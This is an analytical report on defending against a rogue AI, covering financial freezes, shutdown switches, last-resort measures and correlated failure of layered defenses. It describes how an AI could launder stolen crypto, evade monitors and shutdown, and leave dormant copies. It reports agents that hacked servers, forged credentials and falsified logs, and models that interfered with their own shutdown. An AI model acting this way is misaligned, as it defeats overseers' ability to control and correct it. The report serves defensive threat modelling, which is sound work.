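Stablecoin issuers stopped a large part of the money. Tether froze stolen tokens on the Ethereum blockchain 37 minutes after they arrived, and Circle blocked $823 million before the thieves could convert any of it. By November 12, the Justice Department had obtained court permission to seize or restrain more than $1.2 billion of the money that companies had frozen, according to *Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft* (Greig, 2026). On November 23, the department announced that it was seeking permanent forfeiture of over $1.1 billion (US Justice Department, *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency*, 2026).

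Freezing the money did not return it to Binance. One investigator counted about $32 million, or 0.5% of the total, as recovered, but even that was in a locked wallet, and the organization that governs the Arbitrum blockchain had to decide what to do with it. Binance replaced its customers' losses from its own reserves and insurance. For defenders against a rogue AI, the difference between freezing money and returning it hardly matters, because the AI can't spend it either way.

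The thieves had more success with ether and bitcoin. By November 20 they had spread money across more than 27,000 wallets and at least 16 blockchains in 90,000 transactions. They had put at least 2,310 bitcoin, worth $149 million, through "coinjoins", which combine many people's payments into one transaction to obscure whose money went where. A service called Kruw coordinated almost all of these. Reiner (2026) reports in *Binance hack* that Kruw refuses to block the stolen funds. Kruw never holds the coins, so nobody can seize them from it. This is the weakest-link problem again, because the thieves needed only one willing service, even though dozens of companies cooperated with the investigators.

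The thieves had also left 18,270 bitcoin untouched since the attack. Anyone can see these coins, worth over $1 billion, but no company can freeze them. They are useful to the thieves only if someone accepts them.

Investigators stopped a much larger share of the money than in some earlier thefts. Tether froze about $31 million, or 6%, of the $477 million stolen from the FTX exchange in 2022, according to Blockworks' *Security firms track FTX exploiter through Bitcoin mixer*. The Record's *Binance, Huobi freeze some cryptocurrency stolen in $100 million Harmony hack* describes a freeze of $1.4 million, months after that theft. These were individual freezes, so the final totals may have been higher. Part of the improvement at Binance probably came from the size of the theft, which drew attention, and from how much of the money was in stablecoins.

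Tracing can also succeed long after a theft. Hogan Lovells' *US authorities seize US$3.6 billion in Bitcoin* describes how investigators traced most of the 120,000 bitcoin stolen from the Bitfinex exchange in August 2016 to a couple in New York. The seizure came more than five years after the theft, which was soon enough for the bitcoin's owners but would be far too late against an AI that needed the money for only a few months.

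The exchanges and police who would have to act are not always ready. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists found that authorities worldwide had imposed at least $5.8 billion in penalties on cryptocurrency exchanges, and that many cybercrime investigators said they lacked the training to trace stolen coins.

### Would an AI do better than the Binance thieves?

Elliptic found no evidence that AI agents had made decisions about moving the Binance money, according to Radar Digital's *Binance* (2026), although much of the activity looked automated. An AI might move faster, and the 37 minutes that Tether took would be plenty of time for a program to swap stolen stablecoins for ether, which no issuer can freeze.

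But selling a very large amount quickly pushes the price down, and the FTX thief lost significant sums this way. Large amounts are also hard to hide. A coinjoin conceals money among other people's payments, so it works poorly for someone whose money makes up most of the total. People who spoke to Blockworks thought the size of the FTX theft might frustrate the thief's attempts to launder the money. An AI that stole less would avoid both problems and attract less attention.

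Elliptic also saw few signs that the Binance thieves had converted their money into usable cash. North Korea needs cash because most of what it wants to buy is sold only for ordinary money. But a rogue AI mainly needs computing power, and programs can already pay for online services in stablecoins. If some cloud companies accept cryptocurrency without asking where it came from, the AI never needs a bank. Defenders could extend the checks on cloud customers to cover the source of their money, and have cloud companies refuse payments from any address on a published list.

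### How much money takeover would take

Whether financial controls can stop a rogue AI depends on how much its plan costs. The computing power figures in earlier sections give a rough idea of that cost.

| What the AI pays for | Approximate cost | How it might avoid paying |
|---|---|---|
| One highly active agent using a commercial model | $27,000 a year | Use a stolen account, or an employer's |
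| One copy of a 10-trillion-parameter model on 160 rented chips | $4.2 million a year | Break into servers |
| 160 smuggled chips of its own | $6 million, plus electricity | Break into servers |
| A million rented chips | $26 billion a year | Take over a major developer's data centers |

The first three are tiny compared with the Binance theft, but the fourth is not. The $149 million that went through coinjoins would rent the 160 chips for 35 years. If defenders had frozen 99.9% of what the thieves took, the remaining $6.4 million would still have kept one copy of the model running for a year and a half. But the roughly $3.6 billion that nobody had frozen by November 20 would rent a million chips for only 50 days. Financial controls, like controls on compute, can limit how large a rogue AI grows but are unlikely to deprive a small one of the resources it needs to run.

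Human labor may also cost a rogue AI very little. A plan to persuade large numbers of people relies on supporters who believe in a cause and may work for free. If some of them donated money or rented servers in their own names, banks would have no stolen funds to trace. An AI that a government or company has put in charge of purchasing would not need supporters, because it could spend its employer's money.

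The AI could also steal the computing power directly, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. Levchenko and colleagues reported that a thousand ordinary hacked computers cost $200 in 2011. Most home computers could not run a frontier model, but they could store its files, hide the source of its traffic and send its messages.

Plans that require factories, robots or laboratory work are much more exposed, since the AI would have to buy equipment and pay workers. An AI with such a plan would need a regular income, as al-Qaeda in Iraq did. It could still try to get a legitimate company to do the work and cover the expense.

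Nobody knows what share of takeover routes requires large payments. Suppose half of the 50 routes in the earlier model do, each route has a 5% chance of working, and the AI has a 20% chance of getting past the financial controls. The controls would then lower its chance of takeover from 92% to 76%. Perfect controls would lower it only to 72%, because 25 routes would still be open. With coverage that low, finding out which routes an AI could take without large payments would help defenders more than making banks stricter.

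## Keeping the ability to shut a system down

Freezing a rogue AI's money makes it harder for the AI to rent more machines but does not stop the copies already running. Somebody has to switch those off, and how hard that is depends on how far the AI has spread.

| What to stop | Who can order it | How fast | What it costs | What defenders must know first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One job | Staff on duty, or monitoring software | Under a minute at best | Some lost work | Which job is misbehaving |
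| Every copy of a model at one company | The company's leaders, or sometimes a government | Hours to days | Stalled research, and an outage for customers | Which jobs and products use the model |
| A data center | Its owner, or a government with legal power over the owner | Minutes to hours if the owner cooperates | An outage for everyone who uses it | That the AI is there, and whether it is anywhere else |
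| Copies across the internet | Nobody has authority over all of them | Months to years, if ever | Up to the loss of power and communications worldwide | Where every copy is |

### One job

In November 2026 OpenAI announced a central switch for its research computers. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that tracks every research job in which a model produces output, and halts that output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop the job. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains the steps:

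1. Monitoring models examine another model's reasoning and actions. Depending on the risk, they alert staff or pause the job themselves.
2. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's ID to Control Room.
3. The next time the job asks for output, the server that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
4. If Control Room has marked the job as stopped, the server refuses.

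The halt can take up to 35 seconds because servers check a stored copy of the permissions, which can be slightly out of date. OpenAI wants to make the halt immediate.

If Control Room breaks down, or someone turns it off or tampers with it, the servers refuse all requests until it works again. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) recommends this kind of design, in which a compromised switch leaves systems disconnected rather than running. But one fault can stop all of OpenAI's frontier research, and that risk would be harder to accept in a product that hospitals use. Control Room does not cover OpenAI's public services, where the company says it has other ways to take a model offline.

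An agent that produces 5 million tokens a day writes about 2,000 of them in 35 seconds, enough for a few commands. Deciding to stop it takes much longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes simple detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. A likely breach of a critical security boundary pages the safety, security and research teams. If the alert takes 30 minutes to reach them and they take the full 30 minutes allowed to clear it, the agent writes more than 200,000 tokens before anyone shuts it down. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

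Both the software and the staff can fail. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that a model in training at OpenAI reached the internet in September, and monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes. An automatic shutdown failed to end the run, which continued for another two and a half hours. Under the 30-minute rule, staff should have paused it two hours sooner.

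Halting a model's output also does not undo what an agent has already done. Programs it started on other machines may keep running, and passwords it copied still work, so responders have to deal with those separately.

### Every copy at one company

OpenAI had to stop much more than one job after its agents broke into Hugging Face. It paused model output on its research computers for every run that could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It restored a restricted way to run code fairly quickly, then decided job by job what could resume. It also stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. On August 18, its largest planned training run was still on hold, as were many jobs involving Astra, a model that OpenAI thought might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its research.

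A company can stop only the copies it knows about, and OpenAI's staff at first overlooked one version of the models behind the breach. A central list of jobs, like the one in Control Room, should make such an oversight less likely, provided that a job must be on the list to run.

METR concluded that a rogue deployment could not have survived a high-priority shutdown effort. That conclusion would hold even if the shutdown took several days, so readers cannot tell from it whether Anthropic, Google or Meta could match OpenAI's 35 seconds.

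*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026, advises developers to write down how they will respond to defined scenarios, automate the enforcement of those responses, and build ways to block or terminate agents rapidly. It also recommends running drills, mapping every channel through which a model could copy its weights or run unmonitored, and verifying that containment works before letting agents resume. All ten practices are voluntary, and the agencies deferred a common severity scale to future work.

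Since August 2, 2026, EU law has allowed the European Commission to require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model from the EU market (The Next Web, *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability*, 2026). But it is unclear whether the law covers a model that has never been on the market, and OpenAI says the model behind the July breach never had been. Withdrawing a model from the EU market would also not stop copies running on the developer's own computers elsewhere.

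The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on July 23, would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. After consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order developers to use that ability, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026).

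An order would require a "covered incident". According to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*, these include loss of control and unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, reports that the bill defines loss of control as a model carrying out a risky action that its developer did not intend. The loss-of-control trigger matters more for rogue AI, because an AI preparing in secret might do no visible damage until it was too late to stop it.

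Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* reports that the bill covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a model that took more than $100 million of computing to train. A company that defied an order could pay up to $20 million a day, about 15 times what the smallest covered company earns daily from its model. A company earning $50 billion a year takes in $137 million a day, so it could pay the fine and keep running. The bill was still in committee in September. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Lieu, newly elected to lead the House Democratic caucus, wants Congress to pass the bill before the current session ends.

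### A data center

Shutting down a whole data center is cruder, but defenders can do it without knowing which job or model is at fault. The data center's owner can do it without the AI developer's agreement. Cutting the electricity from outside works less well, because data centers have backup batteries and generators.

Defenders would usually do best to cut the network connections first and the power later. Disconnecting the building stops the AI from sending its weights elsewhere, and leaving the machines on lets investigators copy their memory, which is lost when the power goes off.

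A deliberate shutdown would mostly harm the cloud provider's other customers. On October 20, 2025, a software fault in Amazon's cloud region in northern Virginia disrupted banks, messaging apps and government websites for most of a day. Amazon's engineers were trying to restore service as fast as they could, but after a deliberate shutdown, the machines would have to stay off until investigators had searched them.

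Gruetzemacher thinks an incident is unlikely to require closing just two or three data centers. An AI that has escaped one data center is probably already in many places, so the response would go straight from closing one data center to shutting down whole cloud regions or national networks. This is a good reason to close the first data center early, even on weak evidence.

### Would the AI let anyone shut it down?

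A shutdown order is useless if the AI can prevent it from taking effect. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behavior, tested whether models would do this. They gave models control of a computer and asked them to solve a series of simple math problems. After the third problem, a message warned that the computer would shut down when the model asked for the next one. The researchers counted how often the model interfered with the shutdown program and kept working.

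In an early version of the study, OpenAI's o3 interfered with its shutdown in 79 of 100 runs when it had no instruction to allow itself to be shut down. When the researchers added that instruction, it interfered in seven. The full study ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 models. Interference rates varied widely with the model and the prompt's wording, and the highest was 97%. Models interfered more when the prompt suggested that their survival was at stake.

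Surprisingly, the models also interfered with shutdown more when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. This is one of the more worrying results, because a company would naturally put such a standing rule in the system prompt.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind disputed the early results in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). They argued that the models had received two conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to accept the shutdown, without being told which took priority. When they added a sentence to the instructions saying that the shutdown came first even if it left the problems unfinished, neither o3 nor Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro interfered with the shutdown again. Palisade then clarified its own instructions and reported that o3 and xAI's Grok 4 still sometimes interfered.

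The clarification experiment is good evidence that most of o3's original resistance came from pursuing the task rather than from a wish to survive. It does not explain why mentioning survival made a difference, though a model may be imitating the many stories in which an AI fights for its life. In 2026 Palisade ran the test on a robot dog that had a shutdown button and was controlled by a language model. The model interfered with shutdown in three of ten trials on the real robot and 52 of 100 in simulation. With only ten trials, the true rate on the real robot could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

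A model that blocks its shutdown to finish some arithmetic is just as hard to stop as one that does so to preserve itself, so the cause matters less to defenders than to researchers who study AI psychology. Clearer instructions help only if the model follows them, and by definition a rogue AI may not. In Palisade's tests, the shutdown program was on the computer that the model controlled. The obvious remedy is to put the switch on a separate system, but it would still have to withstand skilled hacking, which OpenAI's agents showed they could do in July.

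### Last resorts against an AI that has spread

No switch can shut down copies of an AI that have spread to thousands of machines with different owners. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation examined three last resorts, each with serious problems: an electromagnetic pulse, a shutdown of the internet, and specialized AI programs that would hunt the rogue one.

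A nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics and send harmful currents through long power lines. In 1962 a US test 400 kilometers above the Pacific put out streetlights in Hawaii, about 1,450 kilometers away. An explosion at that height has a line of sight to only about 3% of the Earth's surface, so covering the planet would take at least 34 of them. The real number would be much higher, because the areas they reach would overlap and the pulse weakens toward the edges of each area.

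Nobody knows how many chips would survive, and metal enclosures would protect some of them. The damage to people is easier to foresee, since hospitals, water pumps and food supplies all need electricity. A data center with working chips and its own generators might keep running after the power grid around it failed. Other nuclear powers could mistake the launches for an attack.

Shutting down the internet would do less physical damage, but the internet has no central switch. It consists of more than 70,000 separately run networks that can route traffic around an outage. A government can disconnect its own country. Egypt did this for five days in January 2011, and most traffic stopped within hours. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, put the direct cost at $90 million. A worldwide shutdown would need nearly every government and large network operator to act together.

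Gruetzemacher notes that a partial shutdown could still disrupt a rogue AI, though copies would probably keep spreading. The effect would depend on where the AI's machines were. A copy running on 20 servers in different buildings would stop as soon as the connections between them failed. If all 20 were in one building, the copy would keep running but could not reach the other copies or anyone outside. The defenders would also lose the connections they need to trace the AI and coordinate with one another.

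Vermeer's third option has two versions. A "hunter/killer" AI would search networks for the rogue AI and erase it. "Digital vermin" would multiply across the same machines and compete with it for computing power, though Vermeer is unsure they could do so effectively. Gruetzemacher points out that a hunter would probably have to be as free of constraints as the AI it was hunting, so defenders would be releasing a second powerful AI that they might not be able to control. Gruetzemacher also considers hunters too slow for the first stage of an emergency, and better suited to finding the remaining copies after other measures have stopped the AI from spreading.

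In August 2003 an unknown programmer released something like a hunter, a worm called Welchia that broke into Windows computers, deleted another worm called Blaster and installed Microsoft's patch for the flaw both worms used. Welchia generated so much traffic that it disrupted networks, and it interrupted the US State Department's system for checking visa applicants. It was a simple program with one fixed target, and a hunter that had to recognize an AI in disguise would be much more likely to attack the wrong thing.

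### What happened to botnets

The best evidence on removing unwanted software from other people's machines comes from botnets, networks of hacked computers that criminals control. Police and technology companies have disrupted many botnets, but the software often came back.

| Botnet | What defenders did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Conficker | Cut off its creators' control in 2009 | Nearly a million machines still had it six years later |
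| Gameover Zeus | Took over its communications in June 2014 | Criminals were spreading a new version within about six weeks |
| TrickBot | Disabled 120 of its 128 known control servers in October 2020 | It survived, and helped to rebuild Emotet a year later |
| Emotet | Seized its servers in January 2021 and removed it from victims' computers in April | It returned in November 2021 |
| Qakbot | Redirected its traffic in August 2023 and sent victims' computers a program to remove it | Criminals were sending out new copies by December |

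These operations were more successful than the last column suggests. Emotet had infected more than 1.6 million computers in under a year, and the police kept it out of action for ten months. Defenders usually succeeded by capturing the few servers that controlled the infected machines. With Emotet and Qakbot, they then used the criminals' control channel to instruct infected machines to delete the malware.

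Cleaning up machines one at a time worked much worse. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten studied Conficker in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (2015), after its creators had abandoned it. Nobody was spreading it on purpose or resisting its removal, but it persisted because owners did not repair their computers. National centers set up to help them had no visible effect.

A dispersed AI would have no central server through which defenders could delete every copy. Botnets usually came back because people who had the software were still free, but an AI would need only one surviving copy. If defenders remove a share r of its machines and the AI then doubles what is left at a steady rate, the number of doublings it needs to recover is

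log₂[1 / (1 − r)]

If a rogue AI loses 120 of its 128 servers, as in the TrickBot operation, it needs four doublings to return to its former size. If it loses 99.9% of them, it needs about ten. At one doubling a day, even the larger loss delays it by only about ten days, unless defenders have also made new machines harder to get.

Defenders looking for running copies of a rogue AI would have far fewer machines to search than Conficker's opponents did. Botnet software is small enough to hide on almost any home computer, while a frontier model needs a cluster of advanced chips to run at a useful speed. But dormant copies need only storage, and Gruetzemacher warns that a contained AI might leave some behind to start again once restrictions ease.

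For this reason Gruetzemacher separates containment, which stops the AI from operating freely, from "threat neutralization", which removes it. If officials restore the networks before neutralizing the AI, they will face the same problem again, as OpenAI did after it restarted its tests in July. Gruetzemacher suggests restarting machines in a restricted "safe mode" until investigators have checked them. Replacing the affected equipment entirely would be the surest method, but Gruetzemacher thinks few governments would do it.

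### Who decides, and on what evidence

Officials would have to choose among these measures without being sure who or what was behind an attack. In RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercise, participants responded to attacks of unclear origin, and the responses that suited one possible attacker conflicted with those that suited another. If a foreign government is behind an attack, for example, a country will want to keep its own AI systems running for defense and hide its weaknesses from that government. If a rogue AI is behind it, the country may need to shut those systems down and ask the same government for help.

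The Communications Act of 1934 allows a US president who proclaims a state or threat of war to close communications facilities in the United States. The law's drafters had foreign powers in mind, and it is uncertain whether an attack by an American company's own AI would count as war or a threat of war.

Gruetzemacher tries to settle some of these choices in advance by sorting responses into three classes:

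| Class | Typical measures | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolating a system, closing at most one data center | Falls on one company and its customers |
| 1 | Closing cloud regions, cutting parts of the network, denying the AI computing power | Widespread disruption |
| 2 | Shutting down power and other critical infrastructure | Catastrophic, and justified only to prevent something worse |

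Within each class, the response depends on whether the loss of control is accidental or the AI is deliberately working against people. Accidents call for circuit breakers, which act automatically and are easy to reset. Stock exchanges use them to halt trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors have similar emergency shutdown systems. Against a hostile AI, Gruetzemacher recommends a series of increasingly severe measures. Officials would authorize each one deliberately and keep it in place until they had verified that the threat was gone.

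The distinction is sensible, but it is hard to apply at the start of an incident. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers, which looks hostile, but they apparently did it to find out how a test was graded, which looks more like an accident of training. A deliberate ladder may also be too slow. Gruetzemacher describes a short period after an AI escapes when it is capable but still depends on a few identifiable machines. Class 0 measures could end the incident during that period, but if officials spend it establishing whether the AI is hostile, they may need Class 1 measures afterward. It would be safer to use circuit breakers for every Class 0 response and reserve the ladder for the more destructive classes.

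In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Barnett and Scher of MIRI propose that governments agree in advance on an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict dangerous AI development and deployment internationally. The agreement could settle who may order its use and what evidence they need. The switch would rely largely on governments knowing where the advanced chips are, so it would help less against copies of a rogue AI on chips that no participating government had tracked.

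### False alarms and delay

For a single job, the cost of waiting quickly exceeds the cost of a false alarm. Suppose, as before, that a needless pause costs $50,000 and a breach costs $50 million, and that an alert has a 10% chance of being real. Pausing at once has an expected cost of $45,000, because nine alerts in ten are false. If staff instead investigate for 30 minutes and then make the right decision, they lose only if the breach happens in the meantime. Should a real rogue AI have a chance r of causing a breach in that half hour, the expected cost of waiting is

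0.1 × r × $50 million

This exceeds $45,000 if r is more than 0.9%. OpenAI's rule lets staff keep a job running while they investigate, which makes sense only if they think a breach in those 30 minutes is very unlikely. A company can also lower the cost of a false alarm by saving each job's progress, so a paused job can resume where it stopped.

At the other extreme, a shutdown over a false alarm could be a catastrophe. Suppose a Class 2 shutdown would kill 100 million people, a takeover would kill all eight billion, and an immediate shutdown would have a 50% chance of preventing the takeover. If there is a 10% chance that the threat is real, shutting down immediately would save an expected 400 million lives and kill 100 million people, a net gain of 300 million lives. But there would be a 90% chance that the shutdown killed 100 million people for nothing, so few officials would order it.

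If they waited until they were certain, they would shut down only if the threat was real, but the AI would have more time to prepare. With these numbers, waiting is better only if the shutdown still has at least a 39% chance of working after they finish checking. A few hours of checking might be worthwhile against an AI that spreads over weeks, but disastrous against one that spreads in a day.

Automating the decision would remove the delay, but Gruetzemacher considers circuit breakers generally unsuitable for Class 2 because a false alarm would do so much harm. An automatic system with a 1% chance of a false alarm each year would have about a 40% chance of at least one over 50 years. Gruetzemacher makes an exception for a breaker with an extreme threshold, in case an AI has already left people unable to carry out a shutdown.

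Governments can make the choice easier by reducing the harm a shutdown would do. Gruetzemacher gives priority to food supplies, medicines and backup power. If preparations like these cut a shutdown's death toll from 100 million to 10 million, officials could justify it on a tenth as much evidence. They would also be more likely to give the order in time, and a rogue AI would have to plan for that.

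## How the defenses could fail together

Any one of these defenses can fail, so companies and governments would want to use several at once. If the defenses fail independently, each additional one that the AI must get past multiplies its chance of takeover by that defense's probability of failing. But in a common-cause failure, one event or weakness defeats several defenses together.

### How much a shared cause matters

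Suppose an AI must get past three defenses and has a 0.1 probability of getting past each one. If the defenses fail independently, the AI gets past all three with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.001.

Nuclear safety engineers have a simple way to allow for shared causes, called the beta-factor model. As the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC, describes it, the model splits a component's failure probability Q into an independent part and a shared part:

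Q = (1 − β)Q + βQ

Here β is the fraction of failures that have a shared cause, and the model assumes that a shared cause disables every component in the group. The probability that n defenses all fail is then about

βQ + [(1 − β)Q]^n

If a tenth of each defense's failures have a shared cause, the three defenses all fail with probability 0.01 + 0.09^3, or about 0.011. This is roughly ten times the probability for independent defenses, and the shared cause accounts for nearly all of it.

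| Failures with a shared cause (β) | Three defenses all fail | Ten defenses all fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | One in ten billion |
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 5% | 5% |
| All | 10% | 10% |

Adding defenses can't bring the total chance that they all fail below βQ. With β at 10%, seven more defenses lower the total only from 1.1% to 1.0%, while halving β for the original three lowers it to 0.6%. It falls further, to about 0.2%, if one of the three shares no causes of failure with the other two. Even if the AI had a 30% chance of getting past that separate defense, the total would be only 0.5%.

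The beta-factor model ignores causes that disable some components but not all. The NRC uses a more detailed model for its own plant assessments and considers the beta factor suitable when information is scarce. Nobody has measured β for defenses against a rogue AI. Records of accidental failures, such as broken pumps, would probably understate it, because an AI would deliberately look for a weakness that all the defenses share.

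### Programs that failed together

Experiments with software give some idea of how often separately built systems make the same mistakes. Engineers had hoped to make critical programs more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and using the answer that most of the versions gave. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently.

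Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were told not to discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass 200 trial cases. Knight and Leveson ran all the programs on the same million random cases. Six never failed, and each of the others was right more than 99% of the time. If programs with these failure rates had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same case about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and in two cases eight programs failed together.

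About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. Programs from both universities had the same faults, so the teaching at one university does not explain the overlap. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder and lead different people into the same error.

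They cautioned that the result might not extend to other programs. Theirs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and written by students. Supporters of the method criticized the experiment, and the two researchers accused them of making inaccurate statements about it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

A repeat of the experiment 40 years later supports the original finding. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to AI coding agents and obtained 48 programs that passed the trial cases. Across a million cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Using several programs still helped, as a majority vote among three failed 131 times on average, while a single program failed 387 times. With independent programs, the vote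 would have failed less than once.

Ron and colleagues traced many of the joint failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Defenders could make a similar mistake by designing every defense around the same description of how a rogue AI behaves.

Testing cannot fully settle whether defenses are independent. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence in systems that must almost never fail. To be 95% confident that three defenses fail together less than once in 1,000 attacks, defenders would have to observe about 3,000 attacks without a joint failure. Staff could stage that many attacks, but the results would apply only to attackers about as capable as those in the test.

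### Waiting for the same alert

Freezing an account, seizing a server and switching off a model look like three separate defenses, but usually all of them wait for somebody to detect the AI. Suppose detection fails 10% of the time, and each response fails 10% of the time even after an alert. The AI then escapes all three responses with probability

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1^3

or 10.1%, about 100 times the figure for three independent defenses. A fourth response that waited for the same alert would lower this only to 10.0%. Identity checks on new customers are partly an exception, because companies apply them to everyone, whether or not they suspect anything.

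Several defenses can also fail in the same incident by coincidence. In September 2026, OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed to stop a model. The model had reached the internet through a gap in the filtering of domain-name lookups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). One such incident is not enough to show whether the two failures had a shared cause or happened together by chance.

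### Records, identities and cryptography

Most of the defenses also rely on the same information. The software that looks for unexplained resources, the staff who investigate its alerts and the official who can order a shutdown may all consult one set of logs. In the July 2026 incident, some agents falsified records of their own actions. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI reports, however, that none of the falsifications it observed affected the logs its monitors see.

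Defenses can also depend on the same identity system. During the same incident, agents obtained a signing key for OpenAI's package server and used it to make administrator credentials that the server accepted. Canceling a stolen credential does not stop an intruder who can make new ones. If a company used one identity system for its logs, cloud accounts and shutdown tools, an AI that controlled that system could get into all of them.

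Nearly all the other defenses depend on cryptography. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that each company's researchers, while testing unreleased models, had discovered flaws in cryptographic methods that help keep the internet secure. Because the flaws lie in the mathematics behind these methods, they had been there all along. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are based on different mathematics.

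The two companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods, so outsiders cannot tell which systems the weaknesses affect. But many of the defenses use digital signatures, so a weakness that let an AI forge signatures could defeat several defenses at once.

| Defense | What the signature proves | What an AI could do by forging it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identifiers | Who sent a request | Pose as a registered agent |
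| Chip location checks | Which chip replied | Answer for a chip that is somewhere else |
| Chip licenses | That the licensing authority approved the chip | License its own chips |
| Cryptocurrency | That the owner approved a payment | Spend other people's coins |
| Remote shutdown | Who gave the order | Cancel the order, or shut down the defenders' systems |

The discovery also shows why β is so hard to estimate. A year earlier, an engineer listing the shared causes could not have included a flaw that nobody knew about. Two companies found such weaknesses separately, so other developers, or a rogue AI that was good enough at mathematics, might find them too.

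The remedy is to replace the affected methods, which takes time. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish moving their own systems to the new standards several years from now, but have since changed their target to the first half of 2027, with critical systems earlier. Chips could take longer, because if a manufacturer built a vulnerable signature check permanently into its chips, owners would have to replace them.

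### Monitors with the same blind spots

Companies increasingly use AI models to monitor other AI models, and a monitor may miss mistakes it would have made itself. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 language models. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong answers. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In another dataset, of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

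Choosing a monitor from a different company reduces shared errors only slightly. In the set of 71 models, two from the same company agreed on wrong answers about two percentage points more often than other pairs. Accuracy mattered more. Pairs in which both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on wrong answers about 14 points more often. The most accurate monitors may therefore be the most likely to make the same errors as the most accurate models they watch.

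These figures do not directly give β, because Kim and colleagues counted how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong, not how often both were wrong. Their test of models as judges is closer to the problem. When one model graded another's answers, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. The effect was stronger when the two came from the same company or model family. Missing a deliberate deception is different from missing a quiz error, so the same figures may not apply.

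Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers that each used a randomly chosen language model to screen job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants were rejected by every employer, compared with the 0.3% expected if each employer had picked its interviewees independently at random. Some of those applicants were probably unsuitable, so not all of the overlap was error, but the 20 screens were clearly not independent.

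Investigators may also depend on the models. The outside researchers who examined the July incident had so many messages and transcripts to read that they relied heavily on AI agents, including one that had taken part in the attack. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* reports that the researchers do not believe this agent deceived them but cannot confirm this.

### One authority and one capability

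If the same official must approve freezing the money, seizing the chips and shutting down the model, a single misjudgment can prevent all three. The official might be unreachable, doubt the evidence or fear the consequences of a mistake. A persuasive AI would need to convince only that official to wait.

An AI's own ability can also link defenses that have nothing else in common. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the AI is a superhuman hacker that gets past any defense 90% of the time, and a 95% chance that it is an ordinary one that gets past each defense 5.8% of the time. The average bypass probability is still 10%, but the chance of getting past three defenses is

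0.05 × 0.9^3 + 0.95 × 0.058^3

or about 3.7%. This is 37 times the figure for independent defenses, even though no defense shares any equipment, staff or software with another. They are all vulnerable to the same skill, and the defenders do not know in advance whether the AI has it. Superhuman deception could have the same effect on monitors, bank staff and officials.

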